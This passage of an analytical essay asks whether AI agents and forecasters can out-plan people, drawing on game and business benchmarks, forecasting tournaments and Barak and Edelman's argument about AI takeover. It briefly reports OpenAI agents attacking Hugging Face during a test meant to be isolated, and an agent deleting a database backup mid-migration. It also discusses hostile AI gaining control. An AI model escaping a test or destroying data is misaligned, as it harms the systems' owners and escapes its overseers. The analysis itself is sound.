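| Random technologies and policies, with neutral settings | 1339 |

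No language model consistently beat the built-in strategist, a set of rules that volunteers had refined for more than ten years. Matching it on general knowledge alone is still a respectable result. But the range of ratings is quite narrow. A 161-point lead over the random strategist means doing better than it only about 72% of the time. The built-in AI handled the details for every strategist, which probably helped even the random one stay competitive.

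Models also tended to stick to a strategy until it was failing. Most changed the kind of victory they were pursuing between two and six times per game, compared with about 20 times for the built-in strategist. Most of the models' changes came when their estimated chance of winning was well below one in eight, the average in an eight-player game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was especially committed to science, spending at least 65% of its time on a scientific victory even when another copy of the model was competing for it. Chen and colleagues leave open whether changing less often is a weakness or sensible persistence.

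### Choosing the best next step

Some of these failures could come from the way an agent makes decisions. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that language models typically judge each action by how good it looks now, not by what it will lead to. An agent that follows this approach, called a greedy policy, picks the action a with the highest immediate score u(s, a) in situation s, carries it out, and then does the same in the next situation.

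Suppose the kettle company's managers have these three options:

| Action this month | Profit this month | Profit next month |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the price | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Advertise | £4,000 | £7,000 |
| Court a supermarket | −£2,000 | £50,000 |

A greedy planner cuts the price and makes £10,000 over two months, while someone who looked one month further ahead would seek the supermarket's business and make £48,000.

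Considering more options doesn't necessarily help. Beam search develops several partial plans at once and keeps those with the best scores so far. If the managers keep the best two plans after the first month, they keep the price cut and the advertising, and drop the supermarket before its order appears. Keeping all three would work here, but in a larger problem, a hundred actions could look better at first than the right one.

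Wang, Wu and colleagues prove that a greedy planner's loss has no upper limit. For any amount M, they can construct a situation in which the greedy planner gets nothing and the best plan gets at least M. This is possible because the immediate scores don't limit what happens afterwards, so all the later reward can depend on first taking an action with a lower score. The same is true of beam search, however many partial plans it keeps. Looking one step ahead is enough to find the best plan in some situations where both methods get nothing, but not if the reward is further away. Managers who looked only two months ahead would still choose the price cut over a supermarket order that was six months away.

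The experiments used questions that an agent answers by following links through a network of facts. To find the birthplace of a film's director, for example, it would go from the film to the director and then to the city. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and ensured that a correct route always existed. Greedy choice and beam search became much less accurate as the routes got longer, while a method that looked ahead got worse more slowly. The first choice accounted for most of this difference. All the methods did equally well when the researchers forced the agent to start with the right link, and all of them failed when it had to start with a tempting wrong one.

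This is good evidence that a greedy planner makes serious early mistakes, but it is less clear that current agents are greedy planners. Wang, Wu and colleagues treat step-by-step reasoning as greedy by definition, but a model can write out the later consequences of an action before choosing it, as Claude Fable 5 did with its cash forecasts. Training can also teach a model that courting the supermarket tends to bring good results later, just as AlphaZero-style programs needed less search after more training. In the Back Bay Battery results, the newer models favoured the business that was already profitable. This looks like greedy planning, but those models may simply have valued profit more.

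### What goes wrong as tasks get longer

Even small error rates compound over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't correct its errors will complete a 32-step task only 19% of the time.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied whether the kinds of mistakes change too. They measured a task's length by the fewest actions needed to complete it, so that repeated failures wouldn't make a short task count as long. Buying wireless headphones for under $200, for instance, takes eight actions. They lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps, such as extra permission checks, or by combining several tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude on websites, computer operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

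The researchers sorted failures into seven types. An agent might:

- fail to notice that its surroundings have changed
- misunderstand an instruction
- make a false assumption
- choose bad steps or put them in the wrong order
- build on its own earlier mistakes
- run out of usable memory
- forget a constraint it was given at the start

One agent that was moving a database deleted the backup before the transfer was complete. Forgetting a constraint is a different kind of mistake. For example, a manager who was told in January never to sell kettles below cost might make an otherwise sensible plan in September to sell them below cost.

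As tasks got longer, planning mistakes and memory errors became the most common types of failure. An AI judge labelled most of the runs, and Wang, Bai and colleagues checked it against human experts on 40 of them. Agreement between the judge and the experts was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among human labellers was lower, at 0.61, which suggests the boundaries between the types are blurry.

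The number of steps agents can handle before failing varies greatly between kinds of work, so no single number marks the limit of what they can plan. An agent controlling a robot might move one coloured cube reliably but fail completely when the task required three moves in a row, while agents on websites handled tasks of similar length.

### How far search and memory help

Wang, Wu and colleagues tried to fix greedy planning with a method called FLARE, which uses Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero does, and replans after every step. Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE often beat GPT-4o, a much stronger model, without it.

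Like a game-playing program, FLARE had an exact model of what each action would do, whereas an agent that runs a company has to build its own world model. The cash forecasts in *CEO-Bench* show that some agents can build models that are useful at least a few weeks ahead. Nobody has shown that adding tree search to these agents would let them beat the rule-based program.

The evidence on memory is mixed. In the Princeton tests, the software cleared the agent's history at the start of each simulated week and left it only its basic instructions and a file of its own notes. Claude Fable 5 could evidently run a company for 500 days this way. When the researchers replaced this software with the commercial programming tools Claude Code and Codex, the models acted less often and did worse. The researchers suspect that instructions meant for software engineering caused this.

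In *Civilization V*, Chen and colleagues gave some AI strategists briefings on the economy, the military and diplomacy, written by another model. The briefings raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 67 points and Qwen 3.5's by 75, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 99. A weaker model wrote the briefings, so they may have left out details that Sonnet would have found on its own.

Better information doesn't stop agents from reacting late either. Unlike the agent that overlooked France, the models in *Civilization V* received a report every turn that covered progress towards victory, yet they still tended to change strategy only when they were losing. An alert about French culture might have saved the first agent, but an agent also has to recognise when a small, steady change will eventually ruin its plan.

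### The 32-step network exercise

Agents can do very well on some long tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, uses a 32-step exercise on a simulated computer network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, a model completed the exercise for the first time. Errors compound over so many steps, so the model could probably notice its mistakes and recover from them.

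The 20-hour network exercise is longer than the 16 hours above which METR considers its own time horizon estimates unreliable, yet the same generation of models struggled to run a small software company. The most likely reason is that the exercise has a fixed goal, and an agent working on a network usually learns quickly whether a step has worked. NovaMind's agent may wait weeks to find out whether a price was too high, and by then its competitors will have changed their products. The network exercise also doesn't require an agent to decide what is worth doing, though its 32 connected steps are still a demanding test of persistence.

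In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a real AI company, during a test that was meant to be isolated. This is evidence that many agents can sustain joint action outside a test environment.

### How the agents compare with skilled people

On well-defined technical work, agents are already faster than skilled people when they succeed, and they can work through dozens of connected steps. They probably do this kind of work better than most individuals, although the human time of 20 hours for the network exercise is an estimate rather than a measurement. AI systems seem to write and judge business plans at near the human level, or perhaps above it by now, since the studies that Allen and McDonald describe used models that are several years old.

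Agents look weaker than people at giving up profit today for growth later. The best evidence is that leading models from late 2025 scored below the average MBA student, and a skilled manager should do better than that. Agents also seem worse than attentive people at noticing slow threats, but the evidence is mostly accounts of individual games. A person who had played hundreds of hours of *Civilization* would know to watch for a cultural victory, and nobody gave the agents comparable practice.

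The longest tests have no human baseline. Chen and colleagues leave matches against people to future research, and the rule-based program is a poor substitute for a chief executive because its designers could see how the simulator worked and try again. A fair comparison would give experienced founders the same $1 million, database and software tools, and only one attempt each. Until someone runs that comparison, it is unclear whether a final balance of $12.6 million is better or worse than a competent person would manage.

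## Does an unpredictable world limit the advantage?

The agents that ran simulated companies often struggled with decisions that took a long time to show results. Better models may overcome this weakness, but part of it could be permanent, since no planner can prepare in detail for events that nobody can predict. Barak and Edelman think this is a serious limit. They expect AI systems to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and marketing, but think an AI chief executive would have a much smaller advantage over a human one, if any.

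### Why extra intelligence might stop helping

Every plan depends on forecasts, and forecasts get worse as they reach further into the future. Barak and Edelman argue that a sophisticated method makes much smaller errors than a simple rule over a short period, but that its errors grow until they are as large as the rule's. Beyond that point, more skill, data or computing power makes no difference. For example, a computer model can forecast tomorrow's temperature far more accurately than someone who just uses the average for the time of year. For a day six months away, the model can do little better than that average, which anyone can look up.

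Kettle sales might follow the same pattern. In these invented figures, the simple rule is to assume that sales will be the same as last year:

| Forecast for | Typical error of the simple rule | Good analyst | Stronger AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next month | 20% | 8% | 3% |
| Six months ahead | 20% | 15% | 12% |
| Five years ahead | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The AI system would help the managers decide how many kettles to make next month, but it would help much less with deciding whether to sign a ten-year lease on a factory.

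Barak and Edelman cite Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. He tells forecasters not to waste time on questions so easy that a rule of thumb answers them, or so hard that no method beats guessing. Effort helps most on questions between these extremes. Barak and Edelman expect this middle range to cover fairly short periods for AI.

They are especially doubtful about elaborate strategies, which they call "three-dimensional chess". A chess program may sacrifice its queen because it has found a good answer to every possible reply, and the only full explanation is an enormous tree of possibilities. A company that followed such a strategy from an AI system would have to trust the system blindly for years. The strategy would also be fragile, because a competitor or a government could do something not in the tree.

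Long-range planning may also be hard for AI systems to learn. Suppose a system gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1 in 50 chance of leading to a dead end. The system will finish a 50-step task 36% of the time, but a 500-step task only about once in 24,000 attempts. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train powerful systems mainly on short-term objectives. This argument depends on current training methods, so a better method could weaken it even if the world remained just as unpredictable.

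### How quickly errors grow in a chaotic system

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially. Barak and Edelman use "chaotic" loosely, but the mathematics of chaos shows why large improvements in measurement can buy surprisingly little extra foresight. If the initial error is e₀, the error after time t is roughly

e₀ × e^(λt)

where λ is the rate at which errors grow. A forecast stops being useful when its error reaches the largest size that the planner can tolerate. Setting the two equal and solving for time gives

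usable forecast time ≈ (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / initial error)

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, so that λ is ln(2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. A planner can tolerate an error of 3.2°C:

| Initial error | Doublings before it reaches 3.2°C | Usable forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1°C | 5 | 10 days |
| 0.05°C | 6 | 12 days |
| 0.0001°C | About 15 | About 30 days |

Halving the initial error extends the forecast by two days, and making it a thousand times smaller extends it by about 20. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* likewise says that, for many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead requires exponentially more measurements.

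However, the planner with the best measurements in this example can see three times as far ahead as the first, which could be very valuable. The formula also assumes that the forecaster understands the system perfectly and is wrong only about its starting state. Real forecasters also make mistakes about how the system works, and a better planner could correct some of these without more precise measurements.

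Chaos also limits some forecasts much more than others. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next January, but we can safely predict that January will be colder than July. Similarly, the kettle company needs only a rough total of customers, which may be predictable even if nobody can predict which customers will visit which shops. Nobody has a good estimate of λ for markets or politics, so although the formula explains how a ceiling could arise, we can't use it to calculate how high the ceiling is.

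### What Swedish test scores say about leaders

Barak and Edelman also look at who makes long-term decisions now. They use data that Dal Bó and colleagues compiled from the Swedish army's entrance tests, which give cognitive scores for men who later entered various occupations:

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
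| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

The chief executives of the largest companies earn three times as much as doctors but have lower scores. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean. They find it implausible that companies would keep choosing the wrong people when they pay them so much.

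The scores are weaker evidence than they look, because companies also choose leaders for many other qualities, such as ambition, contacts and skill with people. Suppose a board picks from the most suitable 0.1% of the population, and suitability has a correlation of only 0.25 with cognitive score. If both follow bell curves, this group would average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean in suitability. Its average cognitive score would be 0.25 × 3.37, or about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, almost exactly the figure for the largest companies. This calculation assumes that every extra point of cognitive ability helps as much as the last. The Swedish averages could therefore reflect either modest but constant returns to intelligence or diminishing ones.

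The average score in the table rises with company size, which hints that ability continues to matter. But the table doesn't show whether more able people run companies better or are just better at getting promoted.

Another problem is that people differ from one another much less than a future AI system might differ from all of them. If we raced cars with 95 to 105 horsepower, we might find that the driver decided most races, but we could not conclude that a car with 1,000 horsepower would have no advantage. Barak and Edelman have a partial answer from computer science. Once a computer passes a fairly low threshold of complexity, it can in principle carry out any computation that a more complicated one can, and its total resources matter more than the design of any one part. They suggest that humanity passed a similar threshold with language, and that individual intelligence has not held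 back human achievement since. But a computer that can do a computation eventually may still not finish it before a deadline.

An army test also can't measure many of the abilities an AI system could bring to a company. No human chief executive can read every customer complaint in an afternoon or work on a hundred problems at once, whatever their score. Barak and Edelman treat test scores as a stand-in for the ability to process large amounts of information quickly, but the scores seem a poor stand-in for what AI systems do. The Swedish data show that a high score isn't enough to make someone a leader, but they provide little evidence of how much an AI system could gain from much greater abilities.

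### Are people close to the limit?

Sotala accepts that prediction has limits, but points out that people may be far from them. He cites results from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, in which volunteers forecast events such as whether Greece would leave the EU. Researchers called the best volunteers superforecasters. The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of probability forecasts. On the version Sotala uses, 0 is perfect and guessing 50% every time scores 0.5. At the end of the first year, superforecasters averaged 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the other participants. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters' score had improved to 0.07.

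According to Sotala, superforecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than other participants were about events 100 days away. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which the gap was larger, at 300 days compared with 60. Either way, some people can forecast at least three times as far ahead as others. Some of the superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts, so they didn't need exponentially more resources. They probably had better models of how events unfold, as well as better information.

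Sotala thinks AI systems could extend this advantage. When people simulate the future in their heads, they typically handle about three causal factors and six steps, while computer models can include thousands of variables. But more variables don't always help. In one of Sotala's examples, an economist used three factors to predict fairly accurately how the Polish economy would respond to market reforms. The economist's main mistake was expecting the government to close unproductive factories as ruthlessly as it had promised. Adding the government's caution to the model would have improved it, and an AI system could make many such corrections.

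But Sotala also notes that the accuracy of political forecasts falls towards chance for events three to five years away, which fits Barak and Edelman's argument quite well. The superforecasters' results show that forecasts of events within about a year can be much more accurate than most people's, but we have much less evidence that any person or AI system could forecast well five years ahead.

People lack expertise in long-range forecasting partly because they rarely get useful feedback. Weather forecasters quickly learn whether they were right, and they become experts. Intelligence analysts face a different problem each time and may never learn whether they were right. AI developers can partly avoid this difficulty. As Hindustan Times explains, they can give a system only the information that was available on some past date, ask it to forecast what happened next, and repeat this with different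 instructions. A person can't forget an election result and try again. In principle, this method could provide feedback on a five-year forecast within minutes, as long as the system didn't learn the answer in training.

*The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (Yudkowsky, 2025) makes fun of the idea that skill stops mattering above some level. The main character, Mr. Humman, is a small-town chess player who believes he has reached the "top tier", where everyone knows the important lessons and nobody is really better than anyone else. He gives himself a 40% chance against Mr. Assi, a visiting International Master, which by the Elo formula would put him only about 70 points behind. Assi beats him easily while editing an essay and playing two other people, but Humman decides he was unlucky because he could not have foreseen losing his last rook.

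Assi could foresee such things. People who can't see a pattern may sincerely believe there is none, so human confidence that the world is unpredictable is weak evidence that it is. But the story doesn't show how much of the world is predictable. Chess has no chance events, and Assi himself says it is a much smaller universe than the Earth, one in which a player can simply be better than another. The CEO-Bench simulation seems to leave much room for better planning. A fixed set of rules beat every language model, but the researchers' loose estimate of the best possible score was more than a hundred times higher.

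### How much a small lead is worth

Even if the best planner can predict events only slightly better than its rivals, it may win far more often than they do. If two companies compete for one supermarket contract, the one with the slightly better forecast of what the supermarket wants may get the whole contract. An army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy can use that forecast to choose when to attack.

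Small advantages also add up over many decisions. Suppose two rival companies compete in 100 markets and one has a 55% chance of winning each. That company will win more than half of them about 82% of the time. With 1,000 markets, it will win more than half over 99.9% of the time. This requires the results to be fairly independent, and one recession or scandal could affect all the markets at once.

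A forecaster can have a valuable lead even when the usual measures of accuracy show only a small improvement. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a study in which prediction markets, where people bet on future events, beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for films. The simple models may already have been close to the best possible, but the percentages also refer to root mean squared error, which stays high for any forecaster when events are uncertain. Suppose a simple model gives both teams a 50% chance in every match, while a better forecaster knows which team has a 62% chance. The better forecaster's error is 0.485 instead of 0.5, an improvement of about 3%. Yet someone who could use those forecasts to bet at even odds would win 62% of the time and soon become rich.

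Something like this has happened on Kalshi, a prediction market. A developer behind Preseen, an AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, which is nearly 16 doublings. Hindustan Times ranks this as the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is an extreme case. FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, gained 6% on a $100,000 portfolio between June and September 2026.

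The developer doesn't expect to repeat the result. He explains in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that his AI had already taken most of the easy money, and that others with similar systems were now competing with him for the rest. A lead in prediction can be worth a lot until the opportunities run out or competitors catch up.

### Steering instead of predicting

A planner can also rely less on long-range forecasts by correcting its course along the way. Suppose a boat's distance from its planned route doubles every two days unless the crew corrects it. If the boat starts 1 km off course, it will be about 1,000 km off after 20 days. But if the crew checks its position every two days and steers back to within 1 km of the route, it will never be more than about 2 km off, and the crew won't need to predict the currents 20 days ahead.

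The kettle company could do the same by starting with a small batch and ordering more if the first kettles sell well. It could also hedge by preparing for several possible results. If a November launch might sell 10,000 kettles or only 2,000, the managers could make 2,000 and pay the factory to reserve time for another 8,000. They could then use the first few weeks' sales to decide whether to make more, without having to predict total sales, provided the factory could deliver before Christmas.

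Finally, planners can make the future more predictable. If a kettle maker signs a contract to sell a supermarket 6,000 kettles at a fixed price, it no longer has to forecast how many that supermarket will buy. A planner with enough money or influence could go much further, for instance by buying its main competitor, which might be far easier than predicting what the competitor would do.

With these methods, long-range planning requires less foresight than Barak and Edelman's argument might suggest. But they don't work for every decision. The crew can't correct the boat's course if it has no fuel, and the company can't easily get out of a ten-year lease. People also revise their plans, hedge and sign contracts, so an AI system gains an advantage only if it does these things faster or better. Barak and Edelman could reply that frequent correction turns a long-term plan into a series of short-term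 decisions, and that people could get AI help with each one.

Barak and Edelman are probably right that detailed long-range strategies have limited value. But a better planner might still gain a large advantage over many years by making thousands of slightly better short-range decisions, each leaving it with more money or more options for the next.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that in many areas, including forecasting and persuasion, much of the error is irreducible because events are partly random, and that people are already close to the limit. In the passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, they predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)", particularly if the humans work in teams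 and especially if they have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

Forecasting is a good test because nobody can look up the answers in advance. When the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched its FutureEval benchmark in February, people still outperformed AI models. Metaculus projected that the models would overtake the combined forecast of its users by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

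According to Astral Codex Ten, the best ordinary models in May were close to the users' combined forecast but well behind the professionals. Specialised systems, which add software to a standard language model, do better. The software guides the model through a long research process, splits questions into parts and sends copies of the model to investigate each one. An earlier Metaculus analysis found that this improved performance about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. On that basis, Astral Codex Ten estimated that the best systems would have scored about 31 in July, compared with 36 for the top professionals. AI scores were rising by about 0.9 points a month, so the gap would take about six months to close.

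Other evidence suggested that the gap had already closed. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its regularly updated set of questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here means the two were statistically indistinguishable. They may have been equally good, or the test may have been too small to show which was better.

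The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal tournament in which people and AI systems forecast the same questions. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and Preseen's system came third. During the summer tournament, Metaculus forecasters gave AI systems a 15% chance of winning it, but an AI system won on 5 September. AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth.

Luck strongly affects the rankings in a single tournament, because there are hundreds of entrants but only about 50 questions. Preseen's system was third in the spring tournament but at one point about fortieth in the summer one. Telling the Future, whose author works with Preseen, compares these tournaments to exhibition matches and doesn't treat them as proof that AI systems are the equals of human forecasters. The tournaments also don't compare AI with entirely unaided humans, because top forecasters already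 use AI to find information and check their analysis.

### What the forecasting results refute

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, says that Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be. This is premature for forecasting. They predicted that AI would not *meaningfully outperform* trained people, and the results so far show AI systems catching up with the best individuals and perhaps moving slightly ahead. Nobody has shown a large lead over a well-organised team of superforecasters with simple software. The idea of a ceiling would gain support if AI scores levelled off near the best human scores, but the prediction will soon be wrong if AI scores keep rising at the present rate. According to Astral Codex Ten, there should be a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two.

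The results also aren't a direct test of Barak and Edelman's argument. Questions in a seasonal tournament are about events in the next few months, and they may well expect intelligence to help over that range. To test their claim, researchers would need to compare forecasts by AI systems, people and simple rules at several time horizons, such as one month, one year and five years, and see whether the differences in accuracy shrink further ahead.

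AI forecasters could matter a great deal even if they never became more accurate than people, because they are much cheaper and faster. Astral Codex Ten's author asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system consulted 212 sources and answered 7% after five minutes, for $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, though the agreement doesn't show that any of them is right. A team of superforecasters could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks to research such a question. At $8 per forecast, the kettle company could get forecasts for 243 possible plans for less than $2,000 in total.

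Those forecasts would be harder than most tournament questions, however, because a planner needs to know what will happen *if* it takes an action. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to the author thought AI systems had probably improved since then but were still behind top superforecasters.

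Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose companies usually cut the price of a kettle when it is selling badly. A forecaster who learns that a company has cut its price should expect low sales, even if price cuts always increase sales. The company's managers need a causal forecast, which predicts the difference the price cut would make. A causal forecast is harder to score, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the cut. The tournaments therefore show that AI systems are good at predicting events, but not yet that they are equally good at predicting the effects of their own actions.

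### Persuasion

The evidence against a ceiling is stronger for persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Both groups were trained in persuasion, so the results are hard to reconcile with the view that human persuasion is already close to the limit.

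It also counts against Barak and Edelman's doubts about "social manipulation", one of the superpowers Bostrom describes. They wrote that being much more intelligent than a dog or a small child doesn't help much when you want to take away its bone or toy. That may be true, but adults can follow arguments and seem to respond to better ones.

The result still doesn't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's exact prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. A donation costs money, but people may be glad to support a cause they care about. Persuading someone to hand over their savings or help a hostile AI system would be a much clearer test, but researchers could not ethically run it in full. The work is also a preprint, so other researchers may find problems with it.

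AI that persuades people in experiments may be less persuasive in politics, where people hear from many sides over a long period. After their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor noted on their website, AI as Normal Technology, that many widely predicted dangers, such as the use of AI to manipulate elections, had not materialised. That could be because AI persuasion has less effect outside experiments, or because few people have seriously tried to use it. A planner could still benefit from persuading one person at a time. If it won over a lender or a retailer, it would have less need to predict what they would do.

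## Does the gap remain when people plan with AI help?

Garry Kasparov played Deep Blue without a computer's help, and the professional canvassers whom AI systems out-persuaded also worked without AI. Outside such tests, people can use AI too. A board can buy an AI sales forecast for a few dollars, and a government worried about being hacked can have AI search its software for weaknesses before hackers do.

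This is why Barak and Edelman compare AI planners with AI-aided people. They distinguish short-term AI systems, whose work people can judge on its own merits, from long-term systems that pursue a strategy for years. Engineers can test a program as soon as it is finished and check a bridge's strength before it is built, but nobody can judge a ten-year company strategy with confidence until it has been carried out. Barak and Edelman argue that people would lose control only if long-term systems were far more powerful than people with short-term ones. A hostile AI would have to beat people who used AI to secure their computers, detect misinformation and monitor other AI systems.

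### The AI adviser and the AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman imagine two ways for a company to use AI in its biggest decisions. In the first, an AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and explains how it would improve something measurable, such as revenue or market share, and people then decide and judge the results. In the second, an AI chief executive chooses an entire strategy, which has no short explanation and works only if the company sticks to it. They doubt that a sensible board would accept this, since people can't agree on which human chief executives were good. They can't rule out an AI whose unexplained judgments are right, but when they wrote, in the days of GPT-3, they saw no sign of one in the successes of deep learning.

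An AI adviser is useful only if people can check a plan that they could not have found. Barak and Edelman point out that checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Physicists took a very long time to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates now learn it. A van delivering to 20 shops can visit them in about 2.4 × 10^18 different orders. If an AI system proposes a route that should take less than eight hours, a manager can check by adding up 21 journey times. Proving that no faster route exists would be much harder, but the company may only need one that is fast enough.

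Suppose the AI adviser tells the kettle company to sell 3,000 kettles over three months at a loss of £5 each, losing £15,000 in total. It explains that a supermarket stocks any kettle with 8% of local sales, and that the company's share should rise from 5% to 8% by one percentage point a month. The managers can ask the supermarket whether it follows the 8% rule. If their share hasn't moved after a month, they can stop, having lost about £5,000. They might never have thought of the plan, but they can carry it out about as well as an AI chief executive could.

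Now suppose the AI tells the company to withdraw its best-selling kettle and promises large profits in year five. Rivals could respond in ten ways each year, and the AI has an answer to every response, so the full justification has 10^5, or 100,000, branches. The managers can't check them all, and they can't use the early results to judge the plan, because profits will fall for four years whether it is working or not.

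This plan resembles a queen sacrifice in chess, but a chess player can check a sacrifice with an engine. If a ten-move plan already has an answer to each of the opponent's 35 or so possible moves at each turn, checking it means going through 35^5 lines, or about 53 million, far fewer than in a full search. That would take a person 20 months at one line per second, but a fast computer could do it in a fraction of a second. The kettle managers have no equivalent engine, because nobody knows the rules that determine what their rivals will do.

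Refusing the plan hurts the managers only if the plan was good. Barak and Edelman expect few such plans to be worth much, because events years ahead are hard to predict. A reader of their essay objected that an AI needs to find only one that works. The objection is fair for a struggle for control, which might happen only once, but the AI would still have to identify that plan using the same poor long-range forecasts.

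### Copying a rival's strategy

People might also respond to a better planner by copying its strategy. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) considers this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy a hostile AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size could use an analogous one to gain about as much influence. The influence has to be flexible, like money, which people can spend on whatever they later decide they want. The name comes from a proof about games such as Hex, where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any move and then use that method, so the second player can't have one.

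Christiano describes an argument by Jessica Taylor about a hostile AI that controls 1% of the world's resources while people control the rest. People divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, each should expect to end up with an equal share, so people should expect to keep 99% overall. To be that effective, the groups would need AI help about as good as the hostile AI's own planning. If hostile AI systems already control most resources, the same argument implies that people should expect to keep only the minority share they hold.

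Christiano presents the assumption as a premise for other arguments, and making it true as a goal for research. He lists eleven ways it could fail. A reader's comment, *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, groups most of them by cause:

- Some goals are easier to pursue than others. It is easier to build AI systems and institutions for goals that are easy to check, and easier to coordinate around simple goals.
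- Some values need people to survive, because only they can decide what to do with the resources in the end. An AI with a fixed goal may not need anyone to survive.
- People may be open to persuasion, which favours whichever values are easiest to argue for.
- Real conflicts can destroy things that both sides want, so one side can gain by threatening destruction.

Another comment, *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, uses a small game to show why destruction matters. Players A and B take turns to press a button, pass or surrender. Whoever presses the button has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both players. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning. Both players value their own victory at 3. B values everything else at 0, but A values B's victory at 2 because it would much rather lose than see both players ruined.

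If A passes, B will press the button, since 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A therefore has these choices:

| A's choice | Expected value to A |
|---|---|
| Press the button | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| Pass, after which B presses | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
| Surrender | 2 |

A surrenders even though it has the same button as B and moves first. A could copy B's strategy, but it isn't worth it because A cares more about avoiding ruin than B does. People facing a reckless AI could be in the same position.

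Wei Dai, who debated the post with Christiano, raised the more basic problem that people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano's reply implies that they don't need to understand it. They could ask their own AI to make money and ensure that they stay in control of it, and leave the details to the AI. Other readers distinguished plans a person can understand from plans a person can only evaluate, for example by having several AI systems check the parts and produce a score.

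The kettle managers could agree to withdraw their best-selling kettle based on such a score. But the AI would then be much closer to a chief executive than an adviser, and the managers would be relying on the systems that proposed and checked the plan to have the same goals as they do.

### From chess teams to engines alone

Chess players have planned with AI help since the 1990s. Some of the world's best players competed with computer help in León, Spain, between 1998 and 2002. "Freestyle" tournaments then allowed any combination of people and programs. An amateur who was an expert in chess software won one of these, surprising people who had expected the grandmasters to win, according to doc.surf's *advanced chess*. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that human-computer teams, known as centaurs, consistently came first in eight large freestyle events between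 2005 and 2008. Chess programs were already better than any person by then. The person's main job was usually to choose between programs that recommended different moves, as the economics blog Marginal Revolution explains in *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024).

The teams' moves suggest a smaller advantage than their tournament results do. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge games by teams and by computers from the same years. The teams chose Stockfish's top move more often than the computers did, and had 85 of the 100 best scores on this measure. But they did slightly worse than the computers on a measure of how much their mistakes weakened their positions.

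Chess engines then improved so much that people had almost nothing to add. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for teams of people and engines since AlphaZero appeared. Marginal Revolution reports that choosing between engines has become useful again, because Stockfish and AlphaZero work so differently, but a program now makes the choice.

Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated such teams to study how a weaker partner can help. One member was Maia, a program that imitates human players and has a rating of about 1900. The other was a version of Leela that had learned only from self-play. When they disagreed, a "manager" program chose between their moves. The results below are from games against Stockfish when Maia and Leela were about equally strong:

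| Who chose the moves | Share of points won |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Team with a strong chess engine as manager | 48–50% |
| Team with a manager trained on the team's own results | 54% |
| Team with a manager that could simulate the rest of the game | 80% |

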